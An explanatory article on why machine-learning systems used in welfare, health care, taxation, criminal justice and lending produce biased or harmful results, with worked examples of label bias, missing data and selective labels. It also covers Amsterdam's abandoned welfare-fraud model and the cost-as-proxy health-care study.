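# Where machine-learning systems fail in deployment: biased data, missing data, feedback loops and absent shutdown mechanisms

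## The stages of a machine-learning system and how errors pass between them

In machine learning, a program derives a rule from records of past cases, instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. The rule, which is called a model, takes in facts about a new case, such as an applicant's assets and number of addresses, and returns a prediction, often a score between 0 and 1. The full system also includes the offices that supply the past cases, the staff who act on the scores, and the records of what happened next, which are often used to build the next version of the model. Lenders use such systems to assess loan applications, and governments use them to pick out benefit claims that may contain errors.

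Builders test a model on cases whose answers they already know before they deploy it. A model can do well on that test and still harm people once deployed. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes fraud-detection algorithms in public benefits that wrongly accused thousands of people. The results included bankruptcy, job loss and psychological trauma. Some agencies hardly test at all. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam never ran code to check whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Amsterdam failed despite extensive testing, so its case is more useful to follow.

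### One model, from old records to live use

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. At the time, caseworkers read every welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who found no wrongdoing more than half the time. The city wanted a model to take over this first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated (Pulitzer Center, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025).

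Amsterdam started with training data, the recorded cases from which a model learns. It used 3,400 past investigations. For each case, the city kept 15 features (the facts that go into the model), including previous benefits and total assets, but left out gender, nationality and age. Each case also needed a label, the recorded answer that the model should learn to predict. Here the label was whether the application had deserved investigation. City employees supplied the labels, and the city admitted that their labelling left room for subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7 percent of the welfare population.

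Training fits the model to the labels. The program computes a score for every case and measures the gap between scores and labels with a quantity called the loss. A common loss for yes-or-no labels is cross-entropy. A case with the label "yes" and a score of p adds −ln p to the loss, and a case with the label "no" adds −ln(1 − p). A score of 0.9 on a "yes" case adds 0.11, and a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers until the average loss stops falling. Because the loss depends only on scores and labels, a wrong label pulls the model towards the wrong answer even as the loss falls.

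Builders hold back some labelled cases to compare and test models. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) gives the example of a loan model with 1,000 records. The builders train on 600, use 100 to choose between candidate models, and keep 300 as a test set that they don't use until they have chosen. Amsterdam went further by running its model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and having experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The trial showed that the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

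The city responded by reweighting the training data. It gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among cases worth investigating, and did the reverse among the other cases. After retraining, the gap almost vanished. In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch register of algorithms, *Researchworthiness*, presented the model as fairer and more accurate than existing practice.

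Someone must set a threshold, the score above which the system or its user acts. Amsterdam set it at 0.56. Applications above that score went to enforcement staff, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes. In a live pilot in 2023, the city put nearly 1,600 applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding faulty applications. Its bias had also changed direction, and it now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city had measured the same biases in caseworkers' earlier decisions. If the pilot had gone well, the city could have retrained the model on the results of the new investigations. Instead, the official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot that November.

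Lighthouse Reports can trace part of this failure to the choice of training cases. A model trained on mostly positive cases will tend to give high scores to a population in which few cases are positive. The threshold of 0.56 was therefore probably too low, and staff received too many flags, which led to needless investigations of applicants two years after the training cases were chosen. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. Sambasivan and colleagues coined the term "data cascades" for this kind of sequence, in which neglected work on data causes model failures at later stages. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) takes up the idea in a study of practitioners. Nobody has shown which stage caused the reversal of the bias.

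### Counting the errors

A hypothetical benefits agency handles 10,000 claims a year, 8,000 from people in group A and 2,000 from people in group B. It overpays 10 percent of the claims in each group, though nobody at the agency knows this. Staff can review 700 claims a year. Last year they found 40 overpayments in the 400 claims they reviewed from group A, and 30 in the 300 they reviewed from group B.

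| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Overpaid claims (true number) | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Claims reviewed | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| Overpayments found | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Overpayments missed | 760 | 170 | 930 |
| Correct claims reviewed | 360 | 270 | 630 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 15% | 7% |
| False negative rate | 95% | 85% | 93% |

The false negative rate is the share of cases with the outcome that a system misses. In group B, the system missed 170 of 200 such cases, or 85 percent. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the outcome that a system flags anyway. Staff reviewed 270 of group B's 1,800 correct claims, or 15 percent, so someone with a correct claim was three times as likely to face a review in group B as in group A. Amsterdam's first model had a smaller imbalance of the same kind, with false positive rates of about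 44 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 26 percent for Dutch ones.

The agency knows the outcomes of only the 700 claims it reviewed, not the other 9,300, so it cannot see most of the table or calculate its false negative rate. It does know that it found overpayments in 10 percent of the claims it reviewed in each group, the same rate that random selection would have achieved. If it records every unreviewed claim as correct, its files will show overpayments in 0.5 percent of group A's claims and 1.5 percent of group B's, and a model trained on those labels will learn a difference in risk that does not exist.

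Suppose the agency buys a model that finds overpayments at three times the rate of random selection. The 700 reviews now find 210 overpayments. The false positive rate drops to 5.4 percent and the false negative rate to 79 percent. Even a perfect model would miss 300 of the 1,000 overpayments, because staff have time for only 700 reviews. With more staff, the agency could lower its threshold and miss fewer overpayments, but with any realistic model it would also review more correct claims.

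The factor of three comes from a model that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses to screen requests for advances, which are repayable early payments of the benefit Universal Credit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective as a random sample. That figure counts a referral as correct if a member of staff then refused the payment, so it measures agreement with DWP's own staff, who may be wrong. DWP also sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests, which gives it some view of what the model misses.

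DWP is also moving closer to the invented agency's task. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports a trial of a model that picks existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. A month earlier, the department said in a written answer (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026) that it uses no such model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. Both statements can be true, because a review checks whether a claim is accurate and need not involve any suspicion of fraud.

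When the outcome is rare, a model with low error rates can still raise many false alarms. Another DWP model picks out urgent messages from Universal Credit claimants. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, it caught 79.7 percent of urgent messages in 2024, a false negative rate of about 20 percent, but only 15.3 percent of the messages it flagged were urgent. If one message in a hundred is urgent, roughly the ratio in the model's development data, those figures imply a false positive rate of about 4.5 percent. This many false alarms is tolerable when a person will read the message anyway, but would be much less so if each flag led to a home visit.

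### Seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag find "biased data", a common explanation for failures like Amsterdam's, too vague to act on, because it treats data as a fixed object and ignores the process that produced it. In their example, a medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, and adding records of more women improves it. Her colleague finds that his hiring model marks women down, but adding more women changes nothing. The researcher had too few examples of women. Her colleague's labels were ratings by people who judged women more harshly, so more ratings of the same kind could only repeat the fault. Calling both datasets biased doesn't show how to fix either model. Some faults also come from later choices and have nothing to do with the data.

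Their framework separates seven sources of harm:

- Historical bias arises when the data record the world accurately and the world itself contains patterns that do harm if a model repeats them, such as the association of "nurse" with women in old text.
- Representation bias arises when the development data contain too few cases from some part of the population for the model to work well there.
- Measurement bias arises when a feature or label is a poor stand-in for the thing that matters, or a worse stand-in for some groups than for others, as arrests are for crimes.
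- Aggregation bias arises when a single model serves groups for whom the same input means different things, such as a song lyric that reads as a threat to anyone who does not know the local rapper.
- Learning bias arises when a choice made in training, such as compressing the model to save memory, widens the gap in performance between common and rare kinds of case.
- Evaluation bias arises when the benchmark (a shared dataset for comparing models) does not resemble the people on whom the system will be used, as with two face benchmarks in which dark-skinned women made up 7.4 and 4.4 percent of the images.
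- Deployment bias arises when people use a model for something other than the problem it was built to solve, as when a court uses a score for the risk of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence.

The categories overlap, and the paper deliberately omits a checklist of cures. Its notation shows why a cure for one source can be useless against another. Let X be the true circumstances of each case and Y the true answer. A sampling step, s, selects some of the cases. Measurement steps, r and t, turn X and Y into the recorded features X′ and labels Y′. Training produces a function f that predicts Y′ from X′. An evaluation step, k, computes a score from f, X′ and Y′. A decision step, h, combines the output of f with whatever else the organisation knows and does.

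Collecting more data changes s, so it helped the heart-attack model, whose fault lay in s, but not the hiring model, whose fault lay in t. The invented agency's reviewers chose claims unevenly, which is a problem with s, and if the agency files unreviewed claims as correct, it introduces errors into t as well.

### Which faults show up in a test score

The notation also shows which errors a test score can miss. Evaluation uses only the model and the recorded data, so it compares f with Y′, never with Y, and does not involve h. An ordinary test therefore cannot detect measurement bias. For example, a hiring model that copies its raters' prejudice will score well against those raters' judgements. The test also misses historical bias, because a model that reproduces an unwelcome pattern counts as correct. Deployment bias cannot appear in the test because nobody has used the system yet.

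Testing can reveal representation, aggregation and learning bias, but only if the tester breaks the score down by group and has enough cases in each. Getting enough cases can be hard. If the invented agency sets aside 30 percent of its 700 reviewed claims, its test set holds 210 claims and about 21 overpayments, 9 of them from group B. Missing one more of those 9 would raise group B's measured false negative rate by 11 percentage points.

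In practice, agencies may also not know who belongs to which group. DWP could check its advances model against only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the claimants it flagged had answered the equality questions. The model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, and the referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. The overall figure of 2.9 did not show this difference. The department judged the model reasonable to keep and promised to retrain it. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, found that the model was still in use the following April and that details of the retraining had yet to appear.

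Evaluation bias is a fault in the test, so a good score is no evidence against it. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, point out that accuracy on held-back data predicts accuracy in use only if both sets of cases follow the same distribution, and that in practice they often do not. The only way to find out whether they differ is to compare the test data with the people the system will be used on.

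Other faults lie outside the model. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of a hiring service run by Barcelona's city council, in which analysts search a commercial platform for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs across seven stages. Men and women fared about equally overall, but for jobs in the middle salary range, women reached the shortlist at 0.786 times the rate of men. American guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. Nobody could determine how much the platform had contributed to this gap, because its vendor kept the matching method secret and the service kept no record of the candidates whom a search had excluded.

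Small disadvantages also multiply along such a chain. If three successive stages each pass one group at 90 percent of the rate of another, every stage is above the 0.8 mark, but the group's overall pass rate is only about 73 percent of the other's. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that effects also compound between components in systems built on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, and that often no single party knows or controls enough to notice.

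Amsterdam had run bias tests, corrected its data and kept people in charge of every decision, but the wrongful flags ended only with the order to stop the pilot. Any earlier safeguard can fail, so an account of a system's data and tests should also cover how to stop the system and carry on the work without it.

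## Bias in the labels and measurements used for training

Amsterdam's model learned from city employees' opinions about which applications deserved investigation. How well such a model works depends on how closely its labels match what its builders care about. Labels can go wrong in three ways, and fixing one may not help with the others.

Historical bias occurs when data accurately records an unequal world. Suresh and Guttag give the example of an image search for "CEO". In 2018, women ran 5 percent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, so a search engine that showed women in 5 percent of its results would be accurate. Google chose to show a higher proportion. Whether a search engine should do so is a question of values, which better data can't settle.

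Measurement bias means that the record is wrong more often, or in a different direction, for some groups. If managers watch one group of factory workers more closely, they will record more mistakes in that group even if its members work as well as everyone else. Features can be biased too. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) points out that the number of days worked in the past three years understates the job stability of women who took maternity leave. Random errors do less damage because they tend to cancel out with enough data.

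A proxy label is a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters, and it can mislead even if every entry is correct. A university that wants successful students might train a model on grades, which miss other kinds of success. Researchers often use "label bias" for both proxy labels and labels with measurement errors.

Arrest labels can have both faults, since arrests stand in for crimes and police don't detect all crimes equally well. The direction of the error can also vary with the type of crime. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) cites evidence that white offenders are somewhat more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for robbery and assault, but warns that counting drug crimes may bias risk estimates.

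The invented benefits agency could have all three problems. If people in group B had less regular wages, the agency might overpay them more often, and an accurate record would show this. Staff also review group B's claims more often, which distorts the record. And if the agency used overpayments as a label for fraud, it would count honest mistakes, including its own, as fraud.

### When the chance of detection differs

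Many labels exist only because someone found something. For these,

recorded rate = true rate × chance of detection,

where the chance of detection is the share of true cases that reach the records. The formula assumes that nobody records a case that isn't there.

The agency's staff reviewed 5 percent of group A's claims and 15 percent of group B's. Suppose they recognise every overpayment they see and choose claims within each group without regard to risk. The agency files unreviewed claims as correct, so the chance of detection equals the chance of review:

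- Group A: 10% × 5% = 0.5%
- Group B: 10% × 15% = 1.5%

The labels alone can't show that the true rates are equal. They would look the same if staff had reviewed both groups equally and group B really had three times the rate of overpayments.

Holding back some of these files as a test set doesn't help, because the test labels contain the same error. The table compares three simple models using the cross-entropy loss described earlier, where lower is better. Each model gives the same score to every claim in a group.

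| Scores the model gives | Average loss on recorded labels | Average loss on true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to everyone | 0.121 | 0.325 |
| 0.7% to everyone | 0.0417 | 0.503 |
| 0.5% to group A, 1.5% to group B | 0.0408 | 0.514 |

The agency's test ranks the models in exactly the wrong order because it relies on the recorded labels, so the model that has learned the false difference between the groups performs best. If the agency then reviews the 700 claims with the highest scores, all of them will come from group B. In its files, this will appear 2.1 times as effective as random selection (1.5 percent against 0.7 percent), but it is actually no better. The agency will have reviewed more than a third of group B's claims and none of group A's, and those reviews will supply the next year's labels.

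Fairness checks that rely on the same labels have the same weakness. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) presents a way to test how much a finding about racial bias depends on assumptions about errors in arrest data. On two criminal justice datasets, even small label biases could call the original conclusion into question.

Biased labels do more damage in some datasets than in others. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, added errors to the training labels of seven public datasets and left the test labels alone. In one dataset, a model trained to identify people with high incomes found a larger share of the high-earning men than of the high-earning women. The gap was 8 percentage points with the original labels, 21 when the researchers relabelled a fifth of the high-earning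 women in the training data as low earners, and 55 when they relabelled all of them. Two other datasets showed no significant change even at that extreme, apparently because their features revealed less about who belonged to which group. The untouched test labels may also have contained errors, so these figures measure only the effect of the added bias.

### Cost in place of need

The best-known case of a harmful proxy label comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used tool at a large academic hospital, linking its scores to the costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients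 between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The tool predicted how much a patient's care would cost the following year, without using race. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, care that year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed worse health among Black patients at the same score.

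The difference arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, $1,801 a year less for the same number of chronic conditions. Much as in the detection formula, cost equals need multiplied by spending per unit of need, so a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate the needs of people who have less access to care. To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

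They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
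| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models were reasonably good at predicting all the outcomes, so a developer could have defended any of the labels. Yet the Black share of the group nearly doubled from the first model to the last. The tool's manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own data from 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

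*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the original label would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. The cost figures support this argument. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with something other than the label.

Researchers have more recently found a similar problem in tax enforcement. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimate that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The range is wide because the IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers had to infer it. They had access to more than 148 million tax returns and about 780,000 audits for the tax year 2014, according to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2023).

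Much of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low earners. The IRS had prioritised overclaimed credits over other kinds of underpayment. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that targeting total underreported tax, with the same number of audits of credit claimants, would lower the share of audited taxpayers who are Black and detect more noncompliance. Each audit would cost more on average because more audits would have to examine business income. Choosing a label can therefore be a decision about policy and budgets even when the agency can measure every option accurately.

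### Labelling reoffending in Catalan prisons

Some labels take legal work to establish. Since 2009, prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. Staff consider the rating in their assessments, which inform decisions on parole and prison conditions. The model is trained on data about former prisoners, labelled by whether each person reoffended within five years of release. A person counts as a reoffender only if they receive a new prison sentence and enter prison to serve it.

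Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, explain why recidivism should not be measured by counting everyone who returns to prison, although that would be easier. Courts can be so slow that a person finishes one sentence and later returns to prison for a crime committed before that sentence began. That person may have committed no crime since being released.

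Re-arrest is another convenient label, used by tools such as COMPAS in the United States. But an arrest shows only that the police suspected someone, and the suspicion may be wrong. Arrest rates also often differ between demographic groups, so a model trained on this label can reproduce differences in policing.

Applying the legal definition by hand is slow and error-prone. The Catalan authorities do it irregularly, which often leaves RisCanvi without recent training data. Singh and Castillo turned the rules into a program that goes through every case in a former prisoner's file:

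1. If the case relates to the sentence the person has just finished, skip it.
2. If the case ended in a conviction, find the earliest crime in it that took place after the release.
3. If the person is in preventive detention, take the date on which the detention began.
4. Ignore cases of any other kind.
5. Label the person a reoffender if the earliest date found is less than five years after the release.

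Specialists at the Catalan justice department checked a random sample of the program's labels and explained any errors. Singh and Castillo revised the rules and repeated the process until the specialists agreed with every label. They then checked the program against the known labels for all releases between 2010 and 2015, and report that it exactly reproduces the official procedure. The resulting dataset covers 17,542 releases, 17 times as many as RisCanvi currently learns from. They used it to train and compare several models.

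This check shows that the program follows the official definition, but that definition misses some reoffending, because someone who commits a crime and is never caught counts as a success. In the new dataset, 42 percent of foreigners and 37 percent of nationals are recorded as reoffending. If the police watch foreigners more closely, some of that difference may come from policing. The rule on preventive detention also looks weaker than the rest. Detention comes before a verdict, and the published outline, which omits finer details, includes no check of when the alleged crime took place.

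### What each remedy repairs

Relabelling works best when the original label is a proxy, as the health-care study shows. It requires experts who understand the subject and records that contain a better measure. The new label may still have measurement errors. A count of chronic conditions, for example, misses any illness that no doctor has diagnosed.

Auditing a random sample deals with uneven detection. Suppose the benefits agency sets aside 200 of its 700 reviews for claims drawn at random, 100 from each group. It should find about 10 overpayments in each sample. If group B had three times group A's rate, and the overall rate were still 10 percent, it would find about 7 in group A's sample and 21 in group B's. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 8 percentage points, so the audit could rule out a threefold gap but would miss a small one. The agency would also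 find fewer overpayments, because the 200 random reviews would find about 20, while a model three times as effective as random selection would have found 60.

Reweighting corrects the totals without new reviews, as long as the agency knows its chances of detecting an overpayment. Staff reviewed one in 20 of group A's claims, so each of the 40 overpayments they found stands for 20, which gives 800. In group B, each of the 30 stands for 6.67, which gives 200. Both totals are correct only because reviewers catch every overpayment in the claims they review. If they missed half of those in group B, the same calculation would put group B's rate at 5 percent instead of 10. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) argues more generally that reweighting relies on strong assumptions about how the bias got into the labels. Amsterdam's reweighting left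 the labels unchanged.

Many organisations remove the protected attribute, such as race or gender, from the model's features. The American health-care tool didn't use race and Amsterdam's model didn't use gender or nationality, but both produced biased results. Removing an attribute leaves other variables correlated with it. Suppose the benefits agency deletes group membership but keeps each claimant's district, and one district contains 80 percent of group B's claims and 10 percent of group A's. The agency will have recorded overpayments in 1.2 percent of that district's claims and 0.6 percent of claims elsewhere. The model can still learn much of the false difference between the groups from the district.

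It is very hard to remove every clue to a person's gender from rich data. Isley and colleagues took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores as the truth. They raised the men's scores and lowered the women's by varying amounts, and trained models on the altered scores. The models didn't receive the applicants' gender and worked from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. Given one application from a man and one from a woman, a simple model could use these numbers to tell which was which 99.6 percent of the time. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender, it could still do so 81.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

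They also derived how much of the added bias a model passes on. If b is the average number of points added for men and taken away from women, then

inherited bias = 2b × strength of the gender signal.

The signal is the average change in the estimated probability that an applicant is male when the same application is rewritten from female to male. It was 0.91 in the original embeddings, so the models would reproduce about 91 percent of the bias in the labels. At the highest level of bias tested, the top fifth of applicants included almost no women, and its true quality fell.

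Leaving out more features can therefore help. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that under label bias, an extra feature can improve predictions of the recorded label but worsen predictions of the true outcome. Isley and colleagues applied this by replacing the embeddings with 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as coursework and work experience. The new model predicted the biased scores less accurately but the true scores more accurately. Rewriting applications to change the applicant's apparent gender revealed almost no bias in its choices.

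This approach takes a lot of expert time, and it fails if the bias affects a factor that belongs on the list. When the researchers added points for degrees in economics, business and engineering, which more men had, the quality of the admitted class fell. Outside an experiment, builders rarely have the true labels they need to check whether removing a feature has helped. In the benefits example, district might also help predict real overpayments.

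Removing an attribute can also make bias harder to find. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch agency that pays student grants used a simple risk profile to help choose which students to check. The profile scored more than 350,000 students and contributed to indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage, against students with a non-European migration background. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), the original auditors needed aggregated figures on students' origins from the national statistics office to measure the effect. An organisation can keep protected attributes for audits without giving them to the model.

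None of these methods can determine how to respond to historical bias. If an audit confirmed that the benefits agency overpaid group B more often, the agency would still have to decide whether to review that group more heavily or simplify the rules that caused the errors.

### Compared with the people it replaces

A biased model may still be better than the staff who would otherwise make the decisions, and some research supports this. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues note that risk assessment tools can judge risk better than people, and Singh and Castillo cite research in which laypeople and experts tended to overestimate the risk of reoffending. The same line of research found that assessments were most accurate when trained professionals followed a structured method and could overrule the model.

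In the health-care study, 19.2 percent of the patients who joined the programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 percent, so the doctors corrected only a little of the tool's bias. But they had seen its output, so these figures don't show how they would have chosen without it.

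To show that a model is better than staff, an organisation has to judge both against an outcome that neither produced. If it used agreement with staff as the test, every disagreement would count against the model. The benefits agency could use its 200 randomly chosen claims. Before the reviews, it would ask the model and its caseworkers to each pick the same number of claims from each sample as likely overpayments. Reviewers who didn't know which claims either had picked would then determine which had been overpaid, and the agency could compare errors by group. With about 20 overpayments in total, it would need several years of such samples to detect anything but a large difference.

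The comparison also has to cover live use, where Amsterdam's model lost most of the advantage it had shown in tests. The agency should also include a model trained on a better label, because in the health-care study changing the label made far more difference than the doctors' judgement did.

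## People, cases and outcomes missing from the data

Defining a label better only helps with cases that have been labelled. Even with a perfect definition of an overpayment, the benefits agency would not know which of the 9,300 claims its staff never reviewed were overpaid. Gaps like this come in four main kinds.

The data may contain too few examples of some group. Suresh and Guttag cite ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images. About 45 percent of the images came from the United States, 2.1 percent from India and 1 percent from China. A model trained on it was worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India than in those from North America or Western Europe. Even a sample that mirrors the population can have this problem, because a group that makes up 5 percent of the population supplies only 5 percent of the examples.

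A dataset may leave out a variable, such as skin type. Researchers have trained models to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, as accurately as experts can. But *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) points out that nobody can measure how well such a model works on different skin types if the dataset doesn't record them.

Rare events may be missing from the records. Suppose a software fault causes the agency to overpay 5 of its 10,000 claims a year. If staff review 700 claims at random, there is a 70 percent chance that they will see none of the 5, which would leave the model with no example to learn from. Finding none would still be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with as many as 40 such claims a year.

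The last kind is selective labels, where an outcome is known only if an earlier decision allowed someone to observe it. The agency's review results are an example.

### Why a value is missing

The harm from missing data depends on why the data are missing. Statisticians call a value "missing at random" if its chance of being missing depends only on recorded facts. The outcomes of the agency's unreviewed claims fit this definition, because a claim's chance of review depended only on its group. That is why reweighting by group recovered the correct totals.

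A value is "missing not at random" if the chance that it is missing depends on the value itself, even among people whose records otherwise match. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claimants have savings above the legal limit. Half of those 100 leave the savings question blank, as do a tenth of the other 900. Among the 860 people who answered, 5.8 percent are over the limit, compared with 36 percent of the 140 who didn't. If the agency fills in the blanks based on the answers it has, it will estimate that about 58 claimants are over the limit instead of 100. It can't detect this error from the forms alone and needs another source, such as bank records.

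Tests can leave out difficult cases in a similar way. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) tested a commercial face recognition system that forensic laboratories use. At its default setting, the system failed to find a face in 22 percent of the images. Most of these were small faces in security-camera stills and video, and such faces are also hard to match. A tester who scored only the remaining images would have overestimated the system's accuracy. Changing one setting cut the failure rate to 3.3 percent.

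### Averages and small samples

A model's overall accuracy can be high even if it does badly on a small group. If the agency's model is correct on 95 percent of the 8,000 claims in group A and 75 percent of the 2,000 in group B, it is correct on 9,100 of 10,000 claims, or 91 percent. Group B has a fifth of the claims but 500 of the 900 errors. If accuracy in group B fell by another 10 percentage points, overall accuracy would fall by only 2 points.

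Reporting results by group solves this problem but runs into another, because small groups give imprecise results. For a detection rate p measured on n known positive cases, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The agency found 30 overpayments in group B last year. If a model detects 24 of them, its measured detection rate is 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. With 300 known overpayments, the margin would be about 4.5 points. But group B has only about 200 overpaid claims a year, so the agency couldn't find 300 in a year even if it reviewed every claim.

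Comparing two groups takes even more cases. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the number an auditor needs. Suppose the true detection rates are 80 percent in one group and 70 percent in the other, and 10 percent of claims in each are overpaid. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap, the agency would need about 5,800 randomly chosen reviews, or more than eight years of its staff's work, because only overpaid claims provide information about detection. By contrast, if the model flagged 20 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other, the agency could detect that difference with about 400 claims and no reviews, because it already knows which claims the model flagged.

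An audit that finds no significant difference may simply have been too small to detect one. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* describes two studies of the same technology. One found racial bias. The other, by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, found that the system was most likely to match Black men correctly and least likely to match white men correctly, but the difference was not statistically significant, so this result doesn't refute the first.

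### Selective labels in lending

A lender learns whether someone will repay a loan only by granting it. Suppose it approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of those borrowers, or 5 percent, default. The default rate for all applicants would be 3 percent if all 400 refused applicants would have repaid, and 43 percent if all 400 would have defaulted. The lender can't tell from its repayment records alone where in that range the rate falls.

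Lenders often narrow it with "reject inference", a family of methods that fill in the missing outcomes. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes several, including giving extra weight to some approved applicants so that they stand in for refused ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions under which the data support an exact estimate:

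- Among applicants with the same recorded facts, approval has nothing to do with whether they would repay. This fails if a loan officer refuses people because of something said in an interview that never reached the file.
- Applicants of every recorded kind have some chance of approval. This fails if the lender refuses everyone without a steady job, because it then has no borrowers from whom to learn about such people.

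Standard corrections may not fix the second failure, even if the file contains everything the officer knew. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest adding labels to the data where experts consistently make the same decision. This works if the experts are right, but the model will learn any prejudice they share. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik tested an older method, reject inference, in consumer credit in 2004 and found that its central assumption held only under narrow conditions.

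Disagreement between loan officers provides firmer evidence. Suppose the lender assigns applications to officers at random. For every 1,000 applications, a strict officer approves 600, and 30 of those borrowers default, while a lenient officer approves 800, and 56 default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would have approved, the extra 200 borrowers account for 26 defaults, a rate of 13 percent. The lender can therefore estimate the default rate for some of the people the strict officer would refuse, but not for the 200 whom both would refuse. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) analyses this approach and concludes that the assumptions needed for an exact answer about all applicants are too strong.

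Selective labels distort testing as well as training. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on credit models in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented both accuracy and fairness for all applicants. The same problem arises in medicine because only patients chosen for testing receive a final diagnosis, as *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) notes. If doctors tend to overlook an illness in some group of patients, the records will contain few confirmed cases from that group, and a model trained on those records may fail to detect it too. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples from child welfare, hiring and financial auditing.

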